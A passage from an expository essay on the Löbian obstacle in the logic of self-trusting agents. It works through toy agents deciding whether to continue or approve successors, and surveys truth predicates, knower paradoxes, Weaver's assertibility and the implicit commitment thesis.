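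Suppose agent n's list has three claims, all with a target of 1.5 × 2⁻ⁿ. The target is 1.5 for agent 0 and 0.75 for agent 1. It is three quarters of what an agent gets if everyone continues, and an agent can reach it only if the next agent continues as well. Let each agent check the claims in this order:

1. Exploding is worth at least the target.
2. Continuing is worth at least the target.
3. Quitting is worth at least the target.

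None of these agents will explode. Exploding is worth −10, so the first claim is false and PA, being sound, doesn't prove it. But agent 0 can't prove that agent 1 is safe. PA can prove that if PA were inconsistent, it would prove every claim, including the first one on agent 1's list, and agent 1 would explode. So if PA also proved that agent 1 won't explode, it would prove its own consistency, which is impossible.

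So PA doesn't prove that continuing is worth 1.5 to agent 0, because this would imply that agent 1 won't explode. The claims about exploding and quitting are false, so agent 0 proves nothing on its list and quits. All the other agents quit for the same reason. Agent 0 gets 0, although it would have got 1 by continuing, since agent 1 would have quit.

Lower targets don't solve the problem. If agent 1 exploded, agent 0 would get −9 by continuing, so PA can't prove that continuing is worth more than −9. An agent whose list of targets goes down to 0 will quit because it will find a proof that quitting is worth at least 0.

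Now swap the first two claims, so that every agent begins by checking whether continuing is worth at least its target. Agent 0 needs agent 1 to continue, agent 1 will do so if it can prove the same kind of claim, and that depends on agent 2. The sequence has no last agent from which one could work backwards. Löb's theorem nevertheless settles the matter. Let φ be the sentence "every agent continues", and reason in PA as follows:

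1. Suppose that PA proves φ.
2. Then for each n, PA also proves that continuing is worth 2 × 2⁻ⁿ to agent n, which is more than its target.
3. This proves the first claim on agent n's list, so agent n continues.
4. That goes for every n, so φ is true.

PA has now proved Prov(φ) → φ. By Löb's theorem it proves φ, and since PA is sound, every agent does continue. Agent 0 gets 2. In the register task, the theorem prevented the agent from having an instance of the soundness schema that it needed. Here the agents can prove the instance because they choose in such a way that a proof that they will all continue would make them continue. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a forum post from 2017, uses Löb's theorem in a related way to design a program that accepts both itself and modified versions of itself as successors.

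This success depends on the order in which the agents list their choices, even though their theory, goal and target are the same under both orderings and none of them explodes under either. The order matters because an agent would make the first choice on its list if PA were inconsistent. If quitting comes first and continuing second, agent 0 can't rule out that agent 1 will quit, so it can't prove that continuing is worth more than 1, and it quits if the target is 1.5. If agent n's target is instead 2⁻ⁿ, which is 1 for agent 0, they all continue.

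Adding the claim "continuing is worth at least 100" to the top of the list makes even the original ordering, which had exploding at the top, harmless. PA will never prove this claim. But if PA were inconsistent, an agent with the longer list would continue instead of exploding, so PA can prove that no agent will explode. The argument from Löb's theorem then works again, and every agent continues.

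An agent with many possible actions, some of them disastrous, would need a list of actions that begins with a harmless one. Someone would have to know in advance which actions are harmless and put one first on every successor's list too.

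## Could a truth predicate let an agent vouch for its own beliefs?

With a truth predicate, an agent could replace the infinitely many statements of the soundness schema with one sentence:

For every sentence x, if Prov(x), then True(x).

Logicians call this the global reflection principle. One argument for it is that the axioms are true and the rules lead only from truths to truths, so every line of every proof is true. An agent needs a word for truth even to state this argument.

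The sentence is worth having only if True behaves like truth. Tarski's requirement was that the theory should prove

True(φ) ↔ φ

for every sentence φ in its language.

### The liar in arithmetic

Tarski's theorem says that no consistent theory containing PA can meet this requirement for its own language. The proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) sets out, depends on the diagonal lemma. For any property that a formula can express, the lemma supplies a sentence that is provably equivalent to the claim that it has that property itself. Löb's sentence L is one example. For the property of not being true, the lemma gives a sentence λ, and the theory proves:

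1. λ ↔ ¬True(λ). This is how we chose λ.
2. λ ↔ True(λ). This is Tarski's requirement, applied to λ.
3. True(λ) ↔ ¬True(λ). This follows from lines 1 and 2.

Line 3 is a contradiction. The sentence λ is a formal version of the liar, "This sentence is not true."

Vann McGee showed in 1992 that there is no single way to keep as many of Tarski's equivalences as consistency allows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005), there are uncountably many maximal consistent collections of these equivalences, and many consistent collections prove false statements about numbers.

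### Truth for a weaker theory

Tarski avoided the liar paradox by letting a truth predicate apply only to sentences that don't contain it. We can do this for PA by adding the symbol True and axioms for how the truth of an arithmetical sentence depends on its parts. "A and B" is true if and only if A is true and B is true. The negation of A is true if and only if A isn't. "For all n, A(n)" is true if and only if A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all true. Let CT be the theory that results when we also allow induction on formulas containing True.

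CT proves that everything PA proves is true. It proves that PA's axioms are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth, and then uses induction on the number of lines in a proof. Since 0 = 1 isn't true, CT also proves that PA is consistent, which PA can't do.

Without the extra induction, the theory proves nothing new about numbers and can't even prove that all logical truths are true. Tarski's equivalences for arithmetical sentences are weaker still, since they don't imply the general claim that a conjunction is true whenever both its parts are.

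In the register task, an agent that reasons in CT can approve a later self that reasons in PA. If PA proves that a pair is right, then "this pair is right" is true, so the pair is right. But the agent can't approve a later self that also reasons in CT. CT's truth predicate doesn't apply to sentences about truth, so the claim that all of CT's theorems are true can't be expressed in CT. CT also can't prove that just its arithmetical theorems are true, because that would prove its own consistency. Adding a second truth predicate, for the language of CT, would give a theory that can prove that all of CT's theorems are true, but not that all of its own are. Adding more predicates produces Tarski's hierarchy, and an agent that relies on it has to move down a level with each later self.

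Saul Kripke objected in 1975 that the hierarchy also excludes harmless sentences. Suppose Nixon says that everything Jones says about Watergate is true, and Jones says that most of what Nixon says about Watergate is false. Each statement would have to be on a higher level than the other, which is impossible. Yet such statements are usually unproblematic, and their truth depends on what else the two men have said.

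### Truth with gaps

Kripke's alternative is a single truth predicate that leaves some sentences without a truth value. He builds it in stages, starting with True undefined for every sentence. "2 + 6 = 8" doesn't mention truth and is already true, so True(2 + 6 = 8) becomes true at the next stage, and True(True(2 + 6 = 8)) at the one after that. A sentence can get a value before all its parts do. For example, "A or B" is true once A is true, whether or not B ever gets a value.

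Once a sentence gains a value, it keeps it. If we continue through infinitely many stages, we eventually reach one after which nothing changes. At that point φ is true exactly when True(φ) is true, even if φ mentions truth. Nixon's and Jones's statements normally have values by then, but the liar sentence never gets one.

Kripke's language can't express the fact that the liar sentence is undefined. If it could, it would contain the sentence "This sentence is either false or undefined", which is a new paradox. The fact has to be stated in a separate metalanguage, which is why Kripke admitted that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us."

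To see what an agent might believe about truth of this kind, we need axioms for it. The best-known set is the Kripke–Feferman theory, which is much stronger than CT and recovers infinitely many levels of Tarski's hierarchy. It proves that the liar λ is true if and only if its negation is. A common version adds an axiom that no sentence and its negation are both true, so it proves that λ isn't true. But "λ isn't true" is equivalent to λ, so this version also proves λ. An agent that reasoned in it would have to conclude that one of its own theorems isn't true.

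Löb's theorem concerns provability, so it applies to these theories whatever axioms they have about truth. If a theory proved both "everything this theory proves is true" and "if True(φ), then φ" for every φ, it would prove its entire soundness schema, and therefore everything. Even if it proved only that 0 = 1 isn't true, rather than the second statement for every φ, it would still prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent.

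The Friedman–Sheard theory has a pair of rules for moving between φ and True(φ). Once either sentence is proved, the other follows, but the rules don't apply under a supposition. The theory has the odd defect that, for some property involving truth, it proves that 0 has the property, that 1 has it, and so on for every number, but also that some number lacks it. Its theorems about ordinary arithmetic are all correct, but it can't prove that it is sound either.

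### The paradox of the knower

An agent might settle for saying that it *knows* whatever it proves. Let K(φ) mean that the agent knows φ, and suppose that:

- If the agent knows φ, then φ. The theory proves this for every sentence φ.
- If the theory proves φ, it also proves K(φ).

Richard Montague showed in 1963 that no consistent theory containing PA can satisfy both. Let δ be the sentence "The agent does not know this sentence", so that the theory proves δ ↔ ¬K(δ). It then proves:

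1. K(δ) → δ. The agent knows only truths.
2. K(δ) → ¬K(δ). This follows because δ is equivalent to ¬K(δ).
3. ¬K(δ). By line 2, K(δ) implies its own negation.
4. δ. This is equivalent to line 3.
5. K(δ). The theory has proved δ, so the agent knows it.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics* (2014) points out that this generalises Tarski's theorem, since any predicate that satisfies Tarski's requirement also satisfies both of these.

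David Kaplan and Montague had published a related result in 1960. As Gorbow (2023) states it in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, they also assume that the agent knows only truths. The agent must know each statement of the form K(φ) → φ and whatever follows in PA from what it knows, but it need not know everything the theory proves.

Let κ be the sentence "The agent knows that this sentence is false", so that κ ↔ K(¬κ). The agent knows that if K(¬κ), then ¬κ. It can infer ¬κ from this in PA, because κ would imply K(¬κ) and therefore ¬κ, a contradiction. The agent therefore knows ¬κ. But κ is equivalent to K(¬κ), so κ is true, and the agent "knows" something false.

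Only the last step uses the assumption that the agent knows only truths. If we read K as belief and drop that assumption, there is no contradiction, but the agent has a false belief. Smullyan's visitor is similarly led into error by believing in his own accuracy. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) concludes that merely believing in one's own soundness is deadly, even for an agent that isn't sound. This is right if "deadly" includes being wrong about κ.

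One way out of the paradox is for the agent to know only truths without knowing that it does. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) shows that this resolves a simplified version. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) gives a short proof of William Reinhardt's result that a knowing machine can't know both that it knows only truths and which program it is. If it knew both, it could prove the sentence "My program never lists this sentence among the things I know", and would then list it, making it false. An agent that plans to rewrite its own program presumably has to know what that program is, so it couldn't also know that it knows only truths.

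Gorbow instead keeps both of Montague's requirements but uses the truth predicate of the Friedman–Sheard theory to express the first, that whatever an agent knows is *true*. Montague's proof then fails at line 1, because K(δ) implies only True(δ), and the rule for inferring δ from True(δ) can't be used under a supposition. The system is consistent, and its agents know each theorem it proves. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can't prove the general claim that its agents know everything it proves.

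### Logics of knowledge and belief

Most logicians who study knowledge treat "the agent knows that" as an operator, which works grammatically like "not", rather than as a predicate that applies to sentences. They can't construct sentences like δ in their usual languages, so the paradox doesn't come up. Seth Ahrenbach argues in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* that this makes these languages poor models of people, who have no difficulty thinking about such sentences. Grim argues in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* that using operators isn't enough to escape the paradox.

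Once a logic allows self-reference, Löb's theorem holds for any operator that meets the derivability conditions. For knowledge, the internal checking condition is positive introspection, which says that an agent that knows φ also knows that it knows φ. Ahrenbach finds that four standard systems fail for this reason.

| Logic | What it describes | What follows with self-reference |
|---|---|---|
| S5 | Knowledge, where the agent also knows what it doesn't know | The agent knows every sentence |
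| S4, from Jaakko Hintikka | Knowledge, with positive introspection only | The agent knows every sentence |
| KD45 | Consistent belief, where the agent knows its own mind | The agent believes a contradiction |
| Kraus and Lehmann's system | Knowledge and belief together | The agent knows and believes every sentence |

KD45, for example, has an axiom that the agent doesn't believe 0 = 1. The agent believes all the axioms, so it believes that if it believes 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it believes 0 = 1.

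Ahrenbach gives up positive introspection, for both knowledge and belief. He considers dropping the principle that knowledge implies truth, but thinks this would go against the whole history of Western philosophy. In one of his two replacement logics, an agent that believes φ never believes that it doesn't know φ. In the other, an agent that believes φ never *knows* that it doesn't know φ.

The drawback is that an agent can know something without knowing that it does. This is realistic for people, but awkward for an agent that plans around its own beliefs. If the agent writes a pair only when it believes the pair is right, it may believe a pair is right and still be unable to predict whether it will write it.

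A more serious problem is that each of Ahrenbach's logics is inconsistent if it allows the sentence δ. Both keep the principle that knowledge implies truth, and in both the agent knows every theorem. Montague's proof derives a contradiction from just these two principles and δ, without positive introspection. Ahrenbach shows that Löb's theorem no longer follows in his logics, but this isn't enough to make them safe for the self-referring sentences he wants to include.

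### Assertible instead of true

Weaver also gives up a principle, but a different one. He replaces truth with assertibility, where a sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. In mathematics this would be a proof, in the everyday sense of an argument that establishes its conclusion, rather than a derivation in a particular formal system. Writing □A for "A is assertible", his axioms are:

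- □(A or B) ↔ (□A or □B)
- □(A and B) ↔ (□A and □B)
- If □A(n) for some n, then □(for some n, A(n))
- □(for all n, A(n)) ↔ for all n, □A(n)
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- A → □A

The last axiom, capture, is that whatever holds is assertible. Weaver reads this constructively, to mean that anyone who has a proof of A can recognise it as one and so also has a proof that A is assertible. Without that reading, the axiom would sound much too strong.

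Weaver leaves out the converse, □A → A, which is called release. Accepting it would mean endorsing every proof at once, including proofs that use release itself, and he regards this as circular.

He also uses intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every sentence is either true or false. In this logic, showing that ¬A leads to a contradiction doesn't prove A. (Weaver restores the usual assumption for sentences of ordinary arithmetic.)

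The liar sentence L is now equivalent to ¬□L. If L holds, then L isn't assertible, but by capture it is, which is a contradiction. So ¬L holds, and by capture ¬L is assertible. In ordinary logic, ¬L would give us □L, but here it gives only ¬¬□L, which is weaker, and the argument stops. If we added release, we would have □L → L, which together with ¬L gives ¬□L. That is equivalent to L, so the system would be inconsistent. If we instead assumed that L is either assertible or not, we could prove that 0 = 1 is assertible.

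### A system that endorses itself

Weaver adds □ and these axioms to a theory S that contains PA. He also adds one further axiom, which says that all the other axioms are assertible. The resulting system, S□, proves that every one of its own theorems is assertible:

1. All the axioms of S□ are assertible. The extra axiom says this about the others, and capture covers the extra axiom itself.
2. If A and A → B are assertible, so is B.
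3. By induction on the number of lines, every sentence that has a proof in S□ is assertible.

S□ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. For each number n, it proves that "n doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1 in S□" is provable, as Feferman showed for other theories. Each of these claims is therefore assertible, and the axiom for "for all" makes the general claim assertible too. PA can't take the corresponding step from provable instances to a provable general claim. This doesn't violate Gödel's second theorem, because without release S□ can't conclude from the assertibility of its consistency that it is consistent.

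Weaver proves that S□ has no false theorems about arithmetic if S is sound. His proof rejects sentences in stages:

- At stage 0, it rejects false equations such as 0 = 1, but no sentence of the form □A.
- At each later stage, it rejects □A if it rejected A at the stage before.
- It rejects A → B if, at the current stage or an earlier one, it rejects B but not A.

The other connectives follow the obvious rules. "A and B", for instance, goes if either part does. A rejected sentence stays rejected.

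Capture is never rejected, because □A is rejected only after A. Release does not hold up in the same way, because stage 0 rejects 0 = 1 but not □(0 = 1), and so rejects □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. Weaver checks that no axiom of S□ is ever rejected. The only rule of proof infers B from A and A → B. If a stage rejects B but not A, it also rejects A → B, so the rule can't derive a rejected sentence from two that are never rejected. S□ therefore proves none of the rejected sentences, which include every false sentence A of arithmetic, along with □A, □□A and so on. This means S□ never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible.

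### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver says an agent may act on all this if its designers adopt the box rule, under which proving □A permits any action that proving A would permit. The rule handles all four of the situations in which his agent M couldn't act on what it knew. For example, suppose M has proved "A, or A is provable". If A is true, then A is assertible by capture, and if A is provable, then A is assertible by the self-endorsement theorem. M has therefore proved □A and may act.

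But the register agent earns $20 for writing a right pair, and proving that "this pair is right" is assertible doesn't establish that the pair is right. The agent needs this missing step, called release, to believe that acting will achieve its goal. The designers know that release is safe for arithmetical sentences if S is sound. The agent can't prove this, so the box rule lets it take the step without giving it the designers' reason for allowing it.

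S□'s endorsement of itself is also weaker than it looks, because the axioms don't require □ to mean anything like "justified". As Weaver notes, they remain consistent if □ holds of every sentence, and then "all my theorems are assertible" is trivially true.

The box rule can even make an agent less safe. Suppose S is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. An agent that acts only on proofs in S will never write 5 and 5, because S is consistent and proves by calculation that this pair is wrong. But S□ proves that 0 = 1 is provable, so it proves that 0 = 1 and anything that follows from it are assertible. Under the box rule, the agent may therefore write 5 and 5 and lose $1,000.

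In earlier work, Weaver included release as a rule of proof, so that anyone who had proved □A could infer A. But a rule that applies only to finished proofs doesn't help an agent decide whether to continue existing, because that decision depends on proofs its later self hasn't found yet.

The agent could accept a weaker guarantee. Suppose the later self will write a pair only after proving □□Right(x, y). The agent can prove that any pair this later self writes satisfies □□□Right(x, y), so an agent that accepts three boxes can approve a later self that requires two. This requires dropping the box rule, because if the later self accepted any number of boxes, the agent would have no definite number to rely on. An agent that accepts seven boxes can have seven successors in a row, as many as an agent that starts from PA(7). Here every successor reasons in the same theory, but each must meet a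 stricter standard than its predecessor before it acts.

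## Is a reasoner already committed to trusting itself?

Someone who accepts PA believes its axioms and relies on its rules. It would be strange for them to add, "But for all I know, PA proves that 0 = 1." Many philosophers of mathematics therefore hold the implicit commitment thesis, that whoever accepts a theory is thereby committed to its soundness, even though the theory can't prove it. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, points out that on this view a theory's consequences include both the theorems it proves and the further claims that anyone who accepts it ought to accept.

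If the thesis is true, the agent in the register task is already committed to the claim it couldn't prove, that if its theory proves a pair is right, then the pair is right.

### Endorsing one theory after another

The thesis comes from a method for strengthening theories. In 1939 Alan Turing started with a theory, added statements that it is reliable, and repeated the step with the resulting stronger theory. The series PA(0), PA(1), PA(2) and so on, which Fallenstein's player descends, is an example of such a sequence. Solomon Feferman studied these sequences in 1962, and later wrote that the acceptability of the larger systems is "implicit in acceptance of the starting theory".

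Turing also proved a completeness theorem. For any true claim that every number has some mechanically checkable property, there is a sequence of this kind that proves the claim at stage ω + 1, one step after combining all the finite stages. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a claim of this form. It therefore seems that a reasoner could settle the conjecture, if it is true, just by repeatedly endorsing itself.

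The proof shows why this is an illusion. PA(ω) has infinitely many axioms, so a reasoner can only specify it by a program that lists them. Consider this program:

1. Check the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, to see whether each is the sum of two primes.
2. After each success, add the axioms of the next theory in the series PA(0), PA(1), PA(2), …
3. After a failure, add the soundness schema for this program's own list of axioms.

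If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program never reaches step 3 and lists exactly the axioms of PA(ω). The reasoner endorses the list by adding the list's soundness schema, then argues, "Suppose the conjecture is false. Then the list contains its own soundness schema, so by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent. But the list is sound, so it cannot be inconsistent, and the conjecture must be true."

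The argument is valid, but endorsing the list is safe only if the program never reaches step 3, which depends on whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. If the conjecture is false, the list is inconsistent and the reasoner has "proved" a falsehood. The reasoner can't know that this was the right way to continue the sequence without already knowing whether the conjecture is true.

Feferman extended the theorem to all truths of arithmetic by adding a stronger principle at each step, *uniform reflection*. It consists of an axiom for each formula φ(x), stating that for every number n, if φ(n) is provable, then φ(n). This would let PA infer "every Goodstein sequence reaches 0" from "for every starting number, it is provable that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0". But choosing the sequence of theories is no easier. The completeness theorems guarantee that a suitable sequence exists without giving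 a method for finding one, and by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem no mechanical procedure can list exactly the truths of arithmetic.

A more careful reasoner can extend the sequence along an ordering only after proving, in a theory it already accepts, that the ordering contains no endless descent. This requirement rules out the Goldbach program unless the reasoner has another proof of the conjecture. Under this restriction, though, the process eventually stops producing anything new. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) notes that one version, which extends a theory of truth with a hierarchy of reflection principles, stops at the ordinal Γ₀.

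Even a perfect way of climbing wouldn't solve the register agent's problem. Each step lets it vouch for the theory it used before, but it needs to vouch for a later self that uses whatever theory it has now.

### Accepting a theory and going no further

In 2015 Walter Dean objected that some people have good reasons to accept a theory without accepting any stronger one. *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (2022) explains his notion of epistemic stability, under which a theory is stable if some view about the foundations of mathematics justifies it but no stronger theory.

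One such view is finitism, which accepts only reasoning about finite objects and step-by-step constructions on them. William Tait interprets this as primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory of the functions that can be computed using loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start. The finitist accepts each of these functions when shown how to build it. But the obvious proof that every theorem of the theory is true needs a single function that can evaluate all of them, and no function of this kind can do that. A finitist who won't endorse the theory's soundness is therefore refusing to use a concept that goes beyond finitism.

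*In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* replies by basing the commitment on mathematical certainty. The idea is roughly that someone certain of a theory's axioms can't consistently leave open whether they lead to a contradiction. This is persuasive for a short list of axioms but less so for an infinite one, since the finitist may be certain of each axiom without having any view about all of them together.

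One compromise holds that everyone who accepts a theory is committed to a minimum, such as the truth of its axioms, but that whether they are also committed to reflection principles depends on why they accept the theory. *On the Concept of Arithmetic Consequence* (2026) instead takes a view inspired by the philosopher Michael Dummett, that no fixed list of axioms captures the concept of arithmetic. Reflection is then the general principle for extending any such list. On this account, someone who accepts PA without extending it has not grasped the whole concept.

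Dean seems right that stopping is coherent. The proof-based agent in the register task, for example, accepts T, has no opinion about T's soundness, and never contradicts itself, although it can't justify staying on.

### A commitment from two small assumptions

Łełyk and Nicolai (2022), in *A theory of implicit commitment*, derive the commitment to uniform reflection from two principles. Roughly stated, they are:

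- *Invariance*: if a simple procedure converts proofs from one list of axioms into proofs from another, and the other way round, both lists carry the same commitments.
- *Generalisation*: if a theory proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all among its axioms, then anyone who accepts it is committed to "for every n, φ(n)".

For example, PA proves the following sentence for each number m: "If m codes a proof in PA that 5 and 5 are right, then 5 and 5 are right." If m codes such a proof, that proof establishes the conclusion. If it doesn't, PA can confirm this by calculation, and the conditional holds trivially.

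We can now add all these sentences to PA as axioms. They are already theorems, so nothing new becomes provable, and by invariance the commitments stay the same. But the new list visibly contains one such sentence for every m. By generalisation, anyone who accepts PA is committed to saying that if *any* number codes a proof that 5 and 5 are right, then they are right. PA can't prove this instance of the soundness schema.

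The argument depends mostly on the generalisation principle, which allows the step that PA can't make, from every instance to the general claim. Invariance allows a whole series of theorems to become axioms, so the principle is stronger than it looks, even though it mentions only axioms. A finitist can refuse the step by accepting every sentence on the list but not the generalisation. Someone without a special reason to refuse will find that awkward to say. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) extends the analysis to repeated commitments and to theories that aren't about arithmetic.

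Cezary Cieśliński instead asks what such a person may believe. He adds a predicate for "believable", with rules that make whatever the theory proves believable, and make a general claim believable if all its instances are. It follows that the theory's consistency is believable, by the argument Weaver used for assertibility. The reasoner treats "φ is believable" as a reason to accept φ when nothing counts against doing so, but can't infer φ from it by logic alone. Głowacki and Łełyk (2024) examine this approach in *Reflecting on believability*, and call the reasoner's situation peculiar because accepting a set of sentences brings commitments that don't follow from it. For the register agent, the important step is the one from "φ is believable" to accepting φ, which takes place outside the theory.

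### Endorsing too much

If the thesis applies to every theory, it commits some people to contradictions. For example, PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" becomes inconsistent once we add the claim that this combined theory is consistent. We could restrict the thesis to sound theories, but Halbach argues that a reasoner must be able to check whether a theory meets any such restriction. A reasoner who could check whether its theory is sound wouldn't need the thesis.

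Halbach admits that this example is silly, since nobody should accept that theory. He therefore looks for reasonable theories with the same problem. One candidate extends PA with a truth predicate that applies to all sentences, including those about truth. Its axioms treat "not", "and" and "for all" as CT's do. Unlike CT, this theory proves nothing new about numbers, but it proves that the laws of logic preserve truth.

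Suppose we now add "everything this theory proves is true", then add the same statement about the stronger theory, and so on. After any finite number of steps, all the theorems about arithmetic are still true. But the theory that combines all the finite steps has the same defect as the Friedman–Sheard theory: for some property, it proves of each particular number that it has the property, and also proves that some number lacks it. One more step adds that everything this combined theory proves is true. Then it is true of each number that it has the property, so by the axiom for "for all", it is true that every number has it. But it is also true that some number lacks it, which is a contradiction.

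Using a separate truth predicate for each level doesn't always prevent inconsistency. Halbach describes a theory with an infinite list of truth predicates, each applying only to sentences that use predicates further down the list. No predicate applies to itself, and all the theory's theorems about arithmetic are true, yet adding uniform reflection makes it inconsistent.

Halbach suspects that implicit commitment is "a delusion". In his view, people who accept PA quickly accept a theory of truth for it, piece together an informal proof that PA is sound, and forget that the proof used anything beyond PA. This fits CT, where proving PA's soundness takes both a truth predicate and extra induction. His view also explains why people feel less confident about theories for which they don't know how to give such a proof. Halbach doesn't consider the matter settled, because one could call his examples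 unreasonable, though it is hard to say why they are.

Heck (2025), in *Truth, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, also finds a sample of arguments for the thesis inadequate. Supporters have used the thesis to argue that a consistency proof can never give us a reason to believe a theory is consistent, since anyone who accepts the theory is already committed to its consistency. Heck suggests thinking of soundness proofs as explanations of *why* a theory's theorems are true, rather than as attempts to persuade anyone that they are.

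PA is sound, so PA(1) and every later theory in the series are sound too. Halbach's examples therefore don't show that endorsing PA is risky. But an agent can't tell from its commitments alone whether its theory is like PA or like one of those examples.

### Trust without proof

Perhaps the agent doesn't need a proof. Horsten (2021) argues in *On Reflection* that a person who accepts a theory can come to have a warranted belief in its consistency without justifying that belief. He calls this epistemic entitlement, an idea the philosopher Crispin Wright developed for the presuppositions of an inquiry. When you measure a table, you presuppose that the ruler isn't changing length. You may rely on this without ever having checked it, if you have no reason to doubt it. Checking would mean trusting some other instrument. Similarly, someone who does arithmetic in PA presupposes that PA won't prove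 0 = 1.

Halbach thinks this makes the belief too easy to acquire. People have made bad mistakes in formulating systems of logic, so we can't take soundness for granted, and he wouldn't accept Horsten's argument in place of a soundness proof in a logic exam. His objection is strongest for a newly invented system. The entitlement looks secure for PA, which people have used for more than a century without finding a contradiction, though by now they also have a good deal of evidence that PA is sound.

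What a person presupposes also depends on how they use the theory. In *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance*, Castaldo and Głowacki study people who use a theory only as a tool. Their example is William Reinhardt's attitude to the Kripke–Feferman theory of truth, one version of which proves the liar sentence. Reinhardt proposed trusting only the sentences that the theory proves to be *true*, which excludes the liar. An agent that uses its theory only to check sums needs to trust even less of it.

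An entitlement can make it reasonable for an agent to stay on, but it doesn't explain how the agent's belief that T is sound enters its decisions. If the agent adds "T is sound" to its premises, it has moved to a stronger theory and needs another entitlement before it can trust a later self that uses the same premises.

### Trusting one's faculties and trusting oneself

Epistemologists face a similar problem about perception, memory and reasoning. Richard Foley argues that we can't defend the reliability of our faculties without using them, so no defence will satisfy someone who doubts them all. We have to begin by trusting them. This trust doesn't justify dogmatism, because he still expects people to reflect critically on their opinions.

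Keith Lehrer gives the belief in one's own trustworthiness a larger role. I accept many things, including that I am trustworthy in what I accept. If I am, then I am trustworthy in accepting my own trustworthiness. Lehrer sees that this is a loop, and compares the belief to the keystone of an arch, which supports the other stones while they support it.

A theory that proved "everything I prove is true" would have a similar loop and, by Löb's theorem, would be inconsistent. Lehrer's loop avoids this because a trustworthy person can sometimes be wrong. "I am trustworthy and I accept φ" implies only that φ is probably true.

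Foley and Lehrer use a fairly thin notion of trust. Linda Zagzebski compares trusting one's faculties to trusting one's car. On a rival account, self-trust is the same kind of thing as trust in another person. When you trust a friend to pick you up from the station, you expect them to come because they care about your need, and you may feel betrayed if they don't bother. If they accept your trust, they take on an obligation to do their best. All of this can happen within one person. Someone preparing a talk can count on themselves to research it carefully because they care about getting it right, and be angry with themselves over a sloppy mistake.

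Its supporters argue that people rely on themselves as well as their faculties, since people decide which questions to ask and which evidence to look for. They add that self-trust works better than mere reliance. A child who does homework only because he has to will do as little as he can get away with, while someone who cares about learning will check their work.

This account fits an agent's relation to its later self better than the comparison with a car does. Survival is worth little if the later self has stopped caring about the goal, however well its faculties work. But a later self that cares deeply about the registers can still write 5 and 5 if its reasoning is unsound, and the richer account gives no new way to rule that out.

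### Being wrong about what is rational

Michael Titelbaum has argued that there is a limit to how far an agent can rationally distrust itself. He starts from the principle that it is never rational to hold a belief while also believing that rationality forbids it. Doing so is a form of *akrasia*, a term that originally meant acting against one's own judgement. *Logical akrasia* (2024) traces much of the recent interest in such cases to the appealing thought that a rational agent's attitudes must fit its beliefs about which attitudes are rational.

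Suppose the register agent has checked that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, and that rationality requires it to believe the pair is right. A respected colleague tells it that rationality forbids anyone to believe a sum they have worked out themselves. Could the agent rationally believe the colleague?

1. The agent's situation requires it to believe that the pair is right.
2. If it could also rationally believe the colleague, it could rationally hold a belief while thinking that rationality forbids that belief.
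3. The principle about akrasia says that this is never rational.
4. So it can't be rational for the agent to believe the colleague.

Titelbaum extends the argument to other mistakes about what rationality requires and concludes that they are irrational no matter how much misleading evidence supports them.

One reply is that the colleague's advice might change what the agent ought to believe about the pair, as evidence of oxygen deprivation does for the pilot. Titelbaum can accept this, because if the agent should now be less confident, it is no mistake for the agent to believe that. But he denies that misleading evidence can make it rational to reject the correct rules for responding to evidence. A critic can still reject the principle about akrasia by arguing that evidence about rationality should sometimes mislead us, just as other evidence does.

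Even if Titelbaum is right, his conclusion helps the proof-based agent very little. It rules out false beliefs about rationality but doesn't require true ones. An agent can avoid such false beliefs by having no opinion about whether its theory deserves trust, but it still can't approve its later self.

### Believing in soundness without reasoning from it

In *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Rogers argues that the obstacle disappears if we stop looking for self-trust inside the agent's theory. The symbols of a logic L have no meaning until a semantic map connects them with things in the agent's environment, so L is sound only relative to such a map. A chess program that doesn't know about castling will draw false conclusions about some games, even if its logic is simple. No proof in L can show that the map is right, just as, according to Hume, no purely logical argument can show that our expectations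 about the world will come true.

Rogers concludes that any agent that acts on its proofs must already believe that L is sound. This belief concerns the relation between L and the world, so it isn't an axiom of L and the agent doesn't use it in proofs. It covers proofs from every source, so the agent can let a faster assistant search for them. Rogers adds that putting the belief into a larger logic, L′, would make L′ inconsistent.

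Abram Demski, replying under the post, points out that this depends on the content of the belief. An agent can safely add "L is sound" if L is in fact sound, but adding "L, together with this very belief, is sound" usually leads to inconsistency. Rogers accepts the correction. But an agent that adds only the first belief can trust only agents that use L alone, not those that also believe L is sound, so it still can't trust itself.

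Demski also asks what role the belief plays in the agent's decisions. If it plays none, the agent will behave like the one in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper and fail in the same way. If the belief does affect decisions, the agent is really using L′. Rogers answers that both the agent and its assistant may hold beliefs that go beyond L, provided they accept only proofs in L. Demski objects that this restriction makes the assistant less capable than the agent or, if the agent obeys it too, leaves the agent unable to approve the assistant.

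In the register task, each of them is right about a different kind of agent. Suppose the agent's program never changes. Each morning it uses L′ to decide whether to stay on, but it writes a pair only after finding a proof in L. Today's agent can prove in L′ that no later self will write a wrong pair, because each will need a proof in L, and L is sound. It doesn't have to trust the later decisions that use L′, since neither staying on nor switching off loses money by itself. The agent can therefore stay on for as long as it likes, as Rogers would hope. But this works because the program uses different standards of proof for the two kinds of decision. That is a change in the agent's design, which a new interpretation of Löb's theorem wouldn't have produced.

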